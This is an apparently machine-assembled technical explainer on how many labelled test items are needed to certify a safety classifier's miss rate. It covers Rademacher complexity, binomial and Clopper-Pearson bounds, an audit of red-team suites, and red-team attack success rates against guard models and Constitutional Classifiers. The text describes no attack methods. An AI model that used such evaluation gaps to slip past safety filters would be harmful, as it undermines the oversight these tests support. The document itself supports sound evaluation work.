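# Empirical Rademacher complexity and the number of test items needed to certify a safety classifier

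## What is certified and what empirical Rademacher complexity measures

Developers of large language models often use a second, smaller model as a safety classifier, or filter, which checks each output before it reaches users and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. Filters make mistakes, and a developer who relies on one will want to state how often. Empirical Rademacher complexity comes from statistical learning theory, which studies how far results on a sample carry over to new cases. It measures how well a set of candidate classifiers can fit random noise on a particular sample, and it appears in upper bounds on their error. These bounds also depend on the sample size, so an evaluator might hope to use them to calculate how many test items to collect.

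Suppose a team wants to publish the claim that its finished filter misses less than 1% of harmful outputs, with 95% confidence. The team has to gather model outputs, pay people to label each one as harmful or harmless, run the filter and count its mistakes. Finding enough harmful outputs costs more if they are rare. Before it starts, the team would like to know how many labeled items it will need to buy.

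### Error rates and certificates

An item is one model output and its correct label. The usual score for a filter is 0-1 loss, which is 1 when the filter's decision on an item is wrong and 0 when it is right. The observed error rate is the average loss over the items the team has. The true error rate, also called risk, is the expected loss on a new item from the same distribution. The team can compute the observed rate exactly, but it cares about the true rate, which it can only bound because it will never have every output the model will produce.

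Two sorts of mistake go into the error rate. The miss rate is the share of harmful outputs that the filter lets through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless outputs that it blocks. If a share p of all outputs is harmful, then

error rate = p × miss rate + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate.

A claim about misses concerns harmful outputs only. The simplest way to support one is to draw the test items from harmful outputs alone, since every error on such a sample is a miss and the true error rate is the miss rate. The bounds below then apply without change, provided that the item count includes only harmful items. (Whether 0-1 loss counts the errors that matter is a separate problem, and a later section takes it up.)

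A certificate is an upper bound on a true error rate that holds with a stated probability over the draw of the sample. The filter's true miss rate is fixed, so "95% confidence" describes the procedure. If many teams followed it with fresh samples, at most 5% of them would publish a false bound. Because samples vary, the bound must add some slack to the observed error rate. A filter that misses 2% of harmful outputs will catch all 100 items in a sample of harmful outputs about 13% of the time, so catching all 100 is not enough to certify a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence.

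These certificates all rest on the assumption that items are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that the team draws each item separately from one fixed distribution. For a claim about deployment, that distribution has to be the one the filter will face there, a condition that real test sets often fail to meet.

A held-out set consists of labelled items that nobody used to train or choose the filter. The error rate observed on such a set is correct on average, though it may be too high or too low in any single sample. If the team tests several candidate filters on the same items and keeps the one with the fewest errors, that error rate is no longer correct on average, because the winner probably did well partly by chance. To certify the winner from those items, the team needs a bound that holds for all the candidates at once. The bound needs more slack when the candidates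 have more ways to score well by chance, and empirical Rademacher complexity measures how much room for chance they have.

### The definition, worked out on two items

Take a sample S of m items z₁, …, zₘ and a set of candidate classifiers. Each candidate produces a string of m zeros and ones on the sample, its loss pattern, and the loss class G is the collection of loss functions behind these patterns. Now toss a fair coin for every item and write down +1 or −1. These random signs σ₁, …, σₘ are Rademacher variables, after the mathematician Hans Rademacher. Mohri, in *Learning with Infinite Hypothesis Sets*, gives the standard definition of the empirical Rademacher complexity of G on S:

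R(G, S) = E_σ [ sup over g in G of (1/m) · (σ₁g(z₁) + σ₂g(z₂) + … + σₘg(zₘ)) ]

The supremum, sup, is in effect the largest value that any member of the class attains, and E_σ is the average over all 2ᵐ equally likely sequences of signs. For a given sequence, a member scores high if its errors fall on the items with plus signs and its correct decisions on the items with minus signs. Because the signs are random, a high average means only that, for almost any sequence, the class contains a member whose pattern of errors matches it.

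Two items are enough to do the calculation by hand. Suppose both are harmful outputs, which a scoring model rates 0.4 and 0.8 for harmfulness. The filter blocks any output whose score reaches a threshold. With the threshold fixed at 0.6, the filter misses the first item and blocks the second, so its loss pattern is (1,0). If the team can set the threshold anywhere, three patterns are possible: (0,0) for a low threshold, (1,0) for a middle one and (1,1) for a high one. The pattern (0,1) cannot occur, because no threshold blocks the output with the lower score and passes the one with the higher score. A richer set of classifiers that can block or pass each output independently produces all four patterns. For each sequence of signs, the table shows the largest value of (σ₁g(z₁) + σ₂g(z₂))/2.

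| Signs | Fixed threshold: (1,0) | Free threshold: (0,0), (1,0), (1,1) | All four patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| +, + | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| +, − | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −, + | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| −, − | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | 0.375 | 0.5 |

A single fixed filter has complexity 0, whichever items it gets wrong, because each error is equally likely to get a plus or a minus sign. For 0-1 losses, the maximum complexity is 0.5 on any number of items. A class reaches this maximum when, for every possible sequence of signs, some filter in the class errs on exactly the items with plus signs. The value is 0.5 because half the signs are plus on average.

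The complexity also equals 0.5 minus the lowest error rate that any candidate achieves when coin tosses replace the true labels, averaged over all possible outcomes of the tosses. In the example, the free threshold reproduces three of the four possible labellings exactly and gets one of the two items wrong on the fourth. Its average lowest error rate is therefore 0.125, which again gives a complexity of 0.375. Koltchinskii (2001), in *Rademacher penalties and structural risk minimization*, used this form to explain what a large value means: a reasonable class should separate positive from negative examples when the labels are correct and should fail to separate them when the labels are random.

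Because the coin tosses replace the true labels, the complexity depends only on the outputs and the candidates' decisions about them. An evaluator can therefore compute it before paying for any labels.

Empirical Rademacher complexity depends on which outputs the sample contains. Suppose the two outputs in the example are identical. Every classifier then treats them alike, so the only possible patterns are (0,0) and (1,1), and the complexity of even the richest class falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

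Empirical Rademacher complexity is easy to compute for a short list of candidate filters. The team draws a sequence of signs, computes the correlation for each candidate, records the largest, and repeats this with new signs until the average settles. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002) proved in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities* that on a large sample even one sequence of signs gives a good estimate. Infinite classes are harder because each sequence of signs requires finding the class member with the fewest errors on randomly labelled data. According to the textbook chapter *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension*, this is NP-hard for some classes, so no efficient exact method is known. An ordinary training run may miss the best-fitting member and give a complexity that is too low, which would invalidate a certificate based on it.

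### Origin, and the contrast with VC dimension

In the early 1980s, before random signs were used to measure complexity, probabilists including Koltchinskii used them to simplify proofs about sample averages. Koltchinskii later remarked that the signs were important in theory but had seen little use in statistical inference. He proposed computing the complexity of a class of decision rules from the data and using it as a penalty when choosing between classes. Bartlett and Mendelson then showed how to derive the complexity of a large class from that of simpler classes inside it, and applied the results to decision trees, neural networks and support vector machines.

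Both papers aim to improve on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the older standard measure of how rich a class is. A class shatters a set of points if its members can label those points in every possible way, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. Thresholds on a single score have VC dimension 1, because they can label any one output either way but no two outputs in all four ways. Intervals on a line have VC dimension 2, rectangles in the plane with sides parallel to the axes have 4, and linear classifiers on d features have d + 1. The number of adjustable parameters does not reliably indicate the VC dimension. Classifiers built from sine waves have only one parameter, the frequency, but they can shatter arbitrarily large sets of points, so their VC dimension is infinite.

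The dimension enters error bounds through a count of patterns. The growth function of a class is the largest number of distinct labellings that its members can produce on m points. If the VC dimension is a finite number d, the growth function is at most (em/d)ᵈ once m is at least d, a result known as Sauer's lemma. For large m this is far below the 2ᵐ labellings that exist. Mohri derives from it a bound in which the term for the richness of the class is

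√( 2d · ln(em/d) / m ).

This term depends only on m/d, the number of items per unit of VC dimension. When m/d is 1,000, the term is about 0.126.

This calculation uses no data. VC dimension depends only on the class, and a bound based on it must hold for every distribution of items, including the least favourable. Koltchinskii described penalties of this kind as conservative upper bounds on the Rademacher penalty and complained that they lead to "prohibitively large sample sizes". For the free threshold on 1,000 outputs with distinct scores, the empirical Rademacher complexity is about 0.025, which can be worked out from the expected maximum of a random walk with 1,000 steps. The complexity is doubled in the error bound, so it contributes about 0.05, compared with 0.126 using VC dimension. If many outputs share the same score, the Rademacher figure falls further while the VC figure stays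 the same. Bartlett and Mendelson also showed that Rademacher bounds can never be much worse than VC bounds.

VC dimension has an advantage for planning a test, though, because the team can evaluate the VC term for any m before collecting data. Computing the empirical Rademacher complexity requires a sample, so to plan with it, the team would need a pilot sample, which could be unlabelled, and an assumption about how the complexity will shrink as m grows.

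### The error bound and its constants

The measure matters because of the following theorem, which Mohri credits to Koltchinskii and Panchenko (2002). Let the sample consist of m i.i.d. items and let losses lie between 0 and 1. Choose a failure probability δ, for instance 0.05 for 95% confidence. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, every member of the class satisfies

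true error rate ≤ observed error rate + 2R + 3 · √( ln(2/δ) / (2m) ),

where R is the empirical Rademacher complexity of the loss class on that sample. The word "every" is what makes the theorem useful. Because the inequality holds for all members together, it holds for whichever one the team picks after looking at the results, by whatever rule, so long as the class was settled before anyone saw the data.

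The slack has two parts. One is the term 2R, which accounts for choosing the filter from a class. It is 0 for a single filter and reaches 1 for a class that can produce every pattern. The bound is then vacuous, because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) note in *Mathematics of Data Science* that the bound is often vacuous for large neural networks.

The last term accounts for sampling error and does not depend on the class. At 95% confidence it is about 0.41 for 100 items, 0.13 for 1,000 and 0.04 for 10,000. With 16 items or fewer it exceeds 1 by itself, and it falls to 0.01 only at about 166,000 items. A team with one fixed filter, a complexity of 0 and no observed errors would therefore still need that many harmful outputs to certify a miss rate of 1% by this formula, while a direct binomial calculation requires about 300.

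Much of that gap comes from the theorem's generality, and some of it is easy to remove. Mohri also states a version that uses the population Rademacher complexity, which is the average of R over all samples of size m that the team might have drawn. Its sampling term is √( ln(1/δ) / (2m) ), without the factor of 3. The team usually can't compute the population complexity because it depends on the unknown distribution. But for a single filter it is 0 under any distribution, so the requirement drops from 166,000 items to about 15,000.

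Published statements of the theorem differ in their conventions, and an evaluator who takes the complexity from one source and the constants from another will get a wrong certificate. Many authors code the classifiers' decisions as +1 and −1 and compute the complexity of the resulting class instead of the complexity of the 0-1 losses. The loss class has half the complexity of the ±1 class, so the equivalent bound for ±1 classifiers contains R where the bound above contains 2R. In the two-item example, the free threshold has complexity 0.75 as a ±1 class and 0.375 as a loss class.

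Bartlett and Mendelson multiply the sum by 2/m where Mohri uses 1/m, and they take its absolute value before taking the maximum over the class. Koltchinskii also takes the absolute value, but with 1/m and a single draw of signs. The absolute value does more than rescale the measure. With it, a single filter has complexity 0 only if it made no errors. In the example, the fixed threshold's complexity rises from 0 to 0.5, while the free threshold and the class of all patterns both have complexity 0.75, so the measure no longer separates them. The effect on a single filter is small on larger samples. For example, a filter with 10 errors on 1,000 items has a complexity of about 0.0025 with the absolute value and the factor 1/m.

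### Why the bound holds

The proof has three steps and uses each assumption about the test set at a specific point. It bounds Φ, the largest gap between true and observed error rate among all members of the class. We cannot observe Φ because it depends on true error rates, but a bound on Φ also bounds the gap for every member.

**Bounded differences.** The loss on an item lies between 0 and 1, so replacing one item in the sample changes each member's observed error rate by at most 1/m. Φ therefore also changes by at most 1/m. McDiarmid's inequality applies to any function of independent inputs when changing a single input has such a limited effect. Here it implies that Φ exceeds its average by more than t with probability at most exp(−2mt²). Setting this bound to δ/2 gives t = √( ln(2/δ) / (2m) ), the square root in the theorem. This step assumes that the items are independent and the loss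 is bounded, but not that the items are identically distributed.

Each assumption matters in practice. If some mistakes counted 100 times as much as others, so that losses ran from 0 to 100, t would be 100 times as large. If the sample contained ten paraphrases of one harmful request that always entered or left together, a single draw could have an effect of 10/m, rather than the maximum of 1/m used in the proof.

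**A ghost sample.** The proof must still bound the average of Φ, which contains true error rates. It replaces them using a ghost sample, a hypothetical second sample of m items. Under the assumption of identical distribution, the ghost items, the real items and the items in the definition of the true error rate all come from the same distribution, so a member's true error rate equals its expected error rate on the ghost sample. The average of Φ is then at most the average, over both samples, of the largest difference between a member's error rate on the ghost sample and its error rate on the real one. This is an upper bound because choosing the member with the largest difference after seeing the ghost sample can only increase that difference on average. The bound compares two finite samples and no longer contains the unknown true error rate.

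**Random signs.** We pair each real item with a ghost item. The two are independent draws from the same distribution, so swapping them does not change the expected value, and we can decide each swap by a coin toss. A swap reverses the sign of that pair's contribution to the difference, which introduces the signs σᵢ. The largest value of a sum is at most the sum of the largest values, so the expression is at most the sum of one part for the ghost sample and one for the real sample. The expected value of each part is a Rademacher complexity, which gives the factor of 2. The items must be independent and identically distributed, because a swap leaves the expected value unchanged only if the two items are interchangeable and no other pair depends on them.

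The proof then applies McDiarmid's inequality a second time to replace the population complexity with the empirical complexity R. Changing one item alters R by at most 1/m, so the population complexity exceeds R by more than t with probability at most δ/2. The bound contains twice the complexity, so the replacement adds 2t to the t from the first step, which gives the factor of 3 in the theorem. Each step fails with probability at most δ/2, so the total failure probability is at most δ.

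Bartlett and Mendelson discuss a closely related measure, the maximum discrepancy. It is the largest difference between any one member's error rates on two halves of the real sample. When it is large, a member's error rate on one set of items may be a poor guide to its error rate on another. They showed that the maximum discrepancy and the Rademacher complexity differ only modestly on average, and that the maximum discrepancy gives an error bound of the same form.

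*Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (Sonoda, Kasaura and colleagues, 2025) gives a machine-checked version of the main argument, including McDiarmid's inequality and the argument from random signs. The proof is written in Lean 4, a program that verifies every inference. Its main theorem differs a little from the one above. It bounds the gap in both directions, takes the absolute value in the definition of complexity, and contains the population complexity, so it leaves out the last replacement and its factor of 3. It also covers only countable classes, whose members can in principle be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is no restriction for software filters, since a computer stores their parameters to a finite number of digits. The theorem assumes that the test items are i.i.d. draws from deployment, which an evaluator still has to establish.

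### Training a filter and certifying one

Most results in learning theory about sample size concern how many examples a learning algorithm needs to find a good classifier in a class. A certifier already has a classifier and wants to know how many test items it takes to bound that classifier's error. The two numbers can differ by orders of magnitude, and only the first depends on VC dimension.

Mohri presents a theorem of Anthony and Bartlett (1999) that, for any learning algorithm and any class of VC dimension d > 1, there is a distribution on which a classifier trained on m examples has an error rate more than √(d/(320m)) above the best in the class, with probability at least 1/64. To come reliably within ε of the best, an algorithm therefore needs at least d/(320ε²) training examples in the worst case. A linear classifier on 9,999 features has VC dimension 10,000, so training it to within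 one percentage point of the best can require 312,500 labelled examples or more. If the VC dimension is infinite, no finite number of examples is enough for all distributions.

Once training is over and the filter is fixed, the loss class has one member and its complexity is 0. The number of fresh items needed for a certificate therefore doesn't depend on d, the VC dimension of the class the filter came from, even if d is infinite. Nor does it depend on how many examples were used in training or how well training went, though a bad filter gets a certificate with a high error bound. The complexity of the original class matters only if the team certifies the filter on its training data or uses the test set to choose among several filters.

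For some tasks between these two, Rademacher complexity does bound the number of samples needed from above and below, though the two bounds are far apart. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) studies how many samples it takes to decide whether an unknown distribution equals a given reference distribution, or whether some yes-or-no rule from a fixed class comes out true noticeably more often under one than under the other. For example, a test might decide whether patients with a certain disease look like the general population or whether some simple rule picks out a group that the disease affects more. Suppose the test has to detect differences as small as ε. If the population Rademacher complexity of the rules at sample size m, under the reference distribution, is at most ε/16, then m plus on the order of ln(1/δ)/ε² samples are enough.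 If the complexity at m is still above 4ε, any test needs at least on the order of √m samples.

Bun and colleagues connect this to PAC verification, in which a party with few labelled samples works with a more powerful party that it does not trust, and must end up with a classifier nearly as good as the best in a class. For a version of this task, they prove a lower limit on the number of samples, again in terms of Rademacher complexity. The measure is relevant there because "nearly as good as the best in the class" is a claim about every member of the class, so the richness of the class affects how many samples are needed to check it. It is not relevant to the team's claim that its filter misses less than 1% of harmful outputs, because that claim is about a single filter.

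Koltchinskii used Rademacher complexity to choose between classes of decision rules, Bartlett and Mendelson used it to bound the error of classifiers on their training data, and Bun and colleagues used it to calculate how many samples are needed to test distributions. None of this amounts to a practice of sizing safety tests by Rademacher complexity, and it is unclear whether any developer has used it to set the size of a published safety suite.

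## How many items a fixed filter needs

Usually, a team fixes the filter's model, prompt and blocking threshold before it sees any test items. Empirical Rademacher complexity is then 0 and doesn't affect how many items the test needs, so the team only has to count errors.

### The exact binomial calculation

Suppose the test consists of n harmful outputs drawn independently from deployment, and the filter's true miss rate is θ. The filter misses each output with probability θ, so the number of misses follows a binomial distribution with mean nθ and variance nθ(1 − θ), as Hsu (2023) explains in *Some uses of the binomial distribution*.

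The chance of a clean test, meaning one with no misses, is (1 − θ)ⁿ. A team that wants to certify a miss rate of at most α from a clean test has to make such a test unlikely for any filter worse than α. With an allowed failure probability δ, it needs (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ, which gives

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

For a miss rate of 1% at 95% confidence, the right-hand side is 298.07, so the team needs 299 harmful outputs. For 0.1% at the same confidence, it needs 2,995. Raising the confidence to 99% while keeping the miss rate at 1% increases the number much less, to 459.

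No analysis can reduce these numbers without further assumptions. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, apply the same formula to object detectors in automated vehicles. They point out that the formula gives the minimum number of items for any test that is valid for every distribution of losses between 0 and 1, provided that fewer errors never weaken the evidence. The best result a filter can get is a sample with no errors, and a filter that misses 1% of items still gets that result on 298 items slightly more than 5% of the time.

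The team can also allow a few misses. It then needs enough items that a filter with a true miss rate of α would have no more than the allowed number of misses with probability at most δ. For a miss rate of 1% at 95% confidence, the team needs 473 items if it allows one miss, 628 if it allows two and 773 if it allows three.

The team must fix n in advance. Suppose it tests 299 items, finds one miss, and then tests another 174 to try to pass under the rule for 473, which allows one miss. A filter with a true miss rate of 1% now has two chances to pass, so it passes 7.6% of the time instead of at most 5%.

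### The Clopper-Pearson bound and the rule of three

If n is fixed, the team does not have to choose the allowed number of misses beforehand. It can count the misses and report the Clopper-Pearson bound, which the statisticians C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published in 1934. After k misses on n items, the upper bound u is the miss rate at which k or fewer misses would have probability exactly δ:

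Σ (i = 0 to k) C(n, i) · uⁱ · (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. Spreadsheets and statistics packages can compute u directly, as the 1 − δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. Three misses on 500 items, for example, give an observed miss rate of 0.6% and an upper bound of 1.54%.

The bound is valid because it falls below the true miss rate θ only if the count is so low that a filter with miss rate θ would produce that count or a lower one with probability less than δ. The total probability of all such counts is also less than δ.

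In learning theory, the same result is called the test set bound. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, recommended that researchers use it to report classification results. Langford called it "essentially perfectly tight", and *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion* (2021) also states that no tighter bound is possible without further assumptions about the distribution.

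With no misses, the bound simplifies to 1 − δ^(1/n). At 95% confidence this is about 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is 2.996. This approximation, called the rule of three, gives a bound of 1% for 300 items and 0.1% for 3,000. With one, two or three misses, the numerator rises to about 4.7, 6.3 or 7.8, respectively.

The numerator also depends on the confidence level, so published bounds are comparable only at the same level. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) tabulates Clopper-Pearson bounds at 90% confidence, where the numerator for a clean sample is 2.3. Its bound for 300 clean items is 0.8%, but at 95% confidence it would be 1.0%.

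If the team samples outputs at random and only one in 1,000 is harmful, it will have to label 299,000 outputs on average to find 299 harmful ones.

### What more general inequalities cost

Hoeffding's inequality applies to the average of any independent losses between 0 and 1. At confidence 1 − δ, its slack is

√( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ),

whatever the observed error rate. Getting this down to one percentage point at 95% confidence takes 14,979 items. The Rademacher theorem's figure of about 166,000 is 11 times as high, mainly because of the factor of 3 in its sampling term.

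A test of 299 items with no errors is enough to certify an error rate of at most 1%. Hoeffding's inequality requires 50 times as many items because it uses only the range of the losses, not their variance. The variance of a 0-1 loss is θ(1 − θ), which is 0.25 for a filter that errs half the time and 0.0099 for one that errs on 1% of items. Observed error rates therefore fluctuate much less around 1% than around 50%, but Hoeffding's slack has to be large enough for both.

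The algebra shows where the factor of 50 arises. In a tighter form of Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a filter with true error rate α has an observed error rate of r or less, where r is below α, is at most exp(−n·h), where

h = r · ln(r/α) + (1 − r) · ln((1 − r)/(1 − α)).

If r is 0 and α is 1%, h is 0.01005 and the required sample is again 299 items. As *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) notes, the familiar form follows from replacing h with the smaller quantity 2(α − r)². Here that quantity is 0.0002, about a fiftieth of h. If r were 50% and α were 51%, the two quantities would be almost identical, and the replacement would barely change the required sample.

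Hoeffding's inequality and the Rademacher theorem require more unnecessary items when the error rate to be certified is lower. If the test finds no errors, Hoeffding's sample size grows with the inverse square of that rate, while the exact binomial sample size grows with its inverse. Certifying a rate of 0.1% then takes about 1.5 million items with Hoeffding's inequality and about 16.6 million with the Rademacher theorem, compared with 2,995 with the exact calculation.

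Bernstein's inequality takes account of the variance. Gorriz (2026), in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, gives its slack as

√( 2σ² · ln(1/δ) / n ) + b · ln(1/δ) / (3n),

where σ² is the variance of a single loss and b is the largest possible distance between a loss and its mean. For a filter with a true error rate of 1%, this comes to one percentage point at about 780 items. The team does not know σ², however, because it depends on the error rate that the test is meant to bound.

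Empirical versions estimate the variance from the sample, and their constants must be chosen carefully. For experiments, Gorriz uses a simplified version whose slack is 2 ln(1/δ)/(3n) when there are no errors. By that formula, 200 clean items would certify an error rate below 1% at 95% confidence. But a filter with an error rate of exactly 1% has a 13% chance of making no errors on 200 items, more than the 5% that 95% confidence allows, so the certificate is not valid.

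These approximations are unnecessary for 0-1 loss, for which *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* recommends always using the exact binomial bound. The general inequalities are useful for losses that can take intermediate values, such as partial credit, because the total loss is not binomial.

### Planning for a good filter to pass

A test of 299 items that allows no misses protects users from bad filters, but it also fails many good ones. A filter with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the certified limit, passes only 22% of the time. The probability that a good filter passes is called the test's power. A larger test that allows some misses gives the same protection and has more power.

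| Misses allowed | Items to certify 1% | Items to certify 0.1% | Chance of passing the 1% test if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing the 1% test if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 4,742 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 773 | 7,752 | 46% | 99% |
| 12 | 1,941 | 19,439 | 82% | over 99% |

To give a filter with a true miss rate of 0.5% at least an 80% chance of passing, the team needs 1,941 items and must allow up to 12 misses. That is more than six times the minimum number of items. If the true rate is 0.1%, 473 items are enough for a 92% chance. The team needs more items as the true rate gets closer to the limit. At 0.8%, an 80% chance takes about 14,000 items.

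Planning therefore requires a guess at the true miss rate, which the team can base on development data. A wrong guess can lead the team to test more items than it needed or to fail to certify a filter that is good enough, but it does not invalidate the certificate.

Comparing two filters takes more data than certifying one, because both harm rates are uncertain, whereas a certificate compares one uncertain rate with a fixed limit. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), distinguishing a harm rate of 0.5% from one of 1% takes about 3,679 prompts per system, for 80% power in a one-sided test at the 5% level.

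### Kaur's audit of red-team suites

Kaur applied the zero-error calculation to eight published suites, including AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. These suites test language models, mostly with prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, and each harmful answer is an error. The same arithmetic applies to a filter if each harmful output counts as a trial and each miss as an error.

A model with a true harm rate of 0.1% has a 73.1% chance of producing no harmful answers on StrongREJECT's 313 prompts and a 59.4% chance on AdvBench's 520, so a clean result on either suite is more likely than not. At a harm rate of 1%, the chance of a clean result on AdvBench falls to 0.5%. Seven of the eight suites have the 299 prompts needed to certify a harm rate below 1%, but none has the 2,995 needed for 0.1%.

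A clean result still gives an upper bound. For AdvBench it is 0.57%, or about one in 174. The largest suite in the audit, a 2,100-question subset of SafetyBench, would give 0.14%, or about one in 701. Kaur recommends that laboratories publish these bounds, which they can calculate from numbers they already have. In nine disclosures by frontier developers, Kaur found only one result that stated both the number of harmful cases and the number of trials.

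Kaur also calculates a harm rate below which no suite of feasible size is informative. A suite counts as informative if a clean result shifts the odds between a given harm rate and half that rate by at least a factor of two. Taking 100,000 independent prompts as the practical maximum, Kaur puts the threshold at about 0.0014%, or one in 70,000. Certification at 95% confidence is a stricter standard, and the lowest rate a team could certify with 100,000 clean prompts is 0.003%, or about one in 33,000.

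The limit of 100,000 is an assumption, and a laboratory with more money could exceed it. Kaur does not claim that any particular category of harm is this rare, and notes that base rates for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) harms are largely unmeasured. The audit also puts different kinds of suites on one scale. For instance, SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions, and the 250 prompts counted for XSTest are harmless ones that test whether a model refuses too often. The figures show what each sample size could support, and do not rank the suites by quality.

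### What current filter test sets can certify

Developers of open filters mostly use the same few public test sets. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) lists the size of six sets of model responses and the harmful share of each. The table converts these shares into counts and gives the lowest miss rate each set could certify at 95% confidence if a filter missed no harmful responses. The last two columns apply the Clopper-Pearson bound to the misses of HaloGuard 2.0, an output filter with 0.8 billion parameters.

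| Test set | Responses | Harmful (approx.) | Bound with no misses | HaloGuard 2.0 misses (approx.) | Bound from those misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF | 5,978 | 3,300 | 0.09% | 696 | 22% |
| BeaverTails | 3,021 | 1,734 | 0.17% | 336 | 21% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 813 | 394 | 0.76% | 31 | 10% |
| WildGuardTest | 1,689 | 282 | 1.06% | 85 | 35% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 200 | 1.5% | 14 | 11% |
| XSTest-Response | 446 | 78 | 3.8% | 5 | 13% |

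Three of the six sets have too few harmful responses to certify a 1% miss rate, even for a perfect filter. WildGuardTest is one of them, because only about one in six of its 1,689 responses is harmful. Only SafeRLHF has enough harmful responses to certify a 0.1% miss rate. The main obstacle for HaloGuard 2.0 is its own miss rate. It misses about 21% of the harmful responses in SafeRLHF, and more items would only bring the bound closer to 21%. The bounds in the last column are also not valid certificates, because Lenin and colleagues chose the filter's two thresholds on these same sets.

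The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) uses the same six sources of responses to compare Alibaba's Qwen3Guard with Meta's Llama Guard 3 and 4. Its results tables give F1 scores without confidence intervals. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall, which is 1 minus the miss rate, and precision, which is the share of blocked outputs that are actually harmful. F1 alone does not determine the miss rate. HaloGuard 2.0 has nearly the same F1 on BeaverTails (83.0) and Aegis 2.0 (83.5), but its miss rates are 19.4% and 7.9%.

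Test sets with the same name can also differ in size. HarmBench has 400 responses in Lenin and colleagues' evaluation and 602 in *ExpGuard* (2026). *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) uses 596, of which 270 are harmful. That paper's version of SafeRLHF has 1,000 harmful responses, so a filter that missed none could be certified to a miss rate of at most 0.30%, compared with 0.09% on the larger version.

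Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, produced in partnership with NVIDIA, tested Qwen3Guard, Llama Guard and other filters on 7,232 items. The largest of its three sets, ToxicChat, supplied 5,083 items, but only about 356 of these (roughly 7%) are toxic. A filter that caught all of them could be certified to have a miss rate of at most 0.84%. The items are user prompts, so the certificate would not cover filtering model outputs.

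*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) describes a much larger, multilingual set of 29,972 responses, 14,314 of them risky. This would be enough to certify 0.02% if the responses were independent draws from deployment, but that is doubtful because they are synthetic and the developers expanded them across languages.

Some developers do report intervals. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports one false alarm on 238 harmless items, a rate of 0.42% with a 95% interval from 0.07% to 2.34%, and 6 misses on 369 violations. The one-sided Clopper-Pearson upper bounds are 2.0% for the false-alarm rate and 3.2% for the miss rate, so the results are compatible with a true false-alarm rate more than four times the observed one.

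Anthropic can use real traffic to measure false alarms from its Constitutional Classifiers, which guard its Claude models against attempts to extract information about CBRN weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly sampled conversations. If the classifiers added refusals without removing any, they added 19, and the upper bound is 0.56%.

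*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the next version of the system flagged 0.05% of production traffic over one month. The paper does not give the number of queries, so a reader cannot compute a bound. If the true flag rate is 0.05%, about 19,400 queries would give an 82% chance of certifying a rate below 0.1%. The queries would not need labels, because counting every flag as a false alarm still gives a valid upper bound on the share of traffic wrongly blocked.

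Misses are harder to measure for these classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues tested their best probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, on about 7,000 exchanges by human red-teamers and found an attack success rate of about 1.4%. With 7,000 independent trials, the upper bound would be about 1.7%. In a separate exercise, red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts against the full system and found one high-risk vulnerability. Treating each attempt as a trial would give a bound of about 0.0024%, but would not bound the miss rate. Cunningham and colleagues record a high-risk vulnerability only when one attack obtains detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions, so an attempt can get harmful content past the classifier without meeting that threshold. Red-teamers also learn from each attempt, and Kaur argues that in such cases the independent trial is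 the whole campaign, which leaves far fewer than 198,000 trials.

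## How many items are needed when the threshold or filter is chosen on the test set

Many teams test several candidates, such as one scoring model at a range of blocking thresholds, several prompts for the same model, or filters from different vendors. If a team picks the candidate with the fewest errors and certifies it on the same items, the sample sizes for a fixed filter no longer apply. Suppose 100 unrelated filters each have a true miss rate of 1%. Each filter has a 5% chance of catching all 299 harmful outputs in a test set, but the chance that at least one filter does so is 99%.

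The Rademacher theorem covers this case if the team fixes the list of candidates before seeing any results. Candidates added afterwards need a different treatment.

### Estimating the complexity of a list

For a fixed list of candidates, the team stores every candidate's 0-1 losses in a table, draws random signs many times, and averages the largest correlation from each draw. All candidates must share the same signs within a draw. The team must take the largest value before averaging, because averaging each candidate's values first would give roughly 0 for any list.

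*Efficient Centrality Maximization with Rademacher Averages* (Pellegrina, 2023) uses estimates of this kind to find the most central nodes of large networks, and reports that a few sign sequences are typically enough. The team can also allow for the remaining error. Reversing one sign changes the largest value by at most 2/m, so by McDiarmid's inequality, the average over t sequences is too low by more than √( 2 ln(1/η) / (tm) ) with probability at most η. For 1,000 sequences, 3,000 items and η = 0.1%, this margin is 0.002. For 100 candidates, the estimate takes 300 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in about a second.

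For a threshold on a single score, the team can find the largest value over all possible thresholds without a list. It sorts the harmful outputs by score and adds up the signs from the lowest score upwards. The largest value is the highest point of this running total, or 0 if the total never rises above 0.

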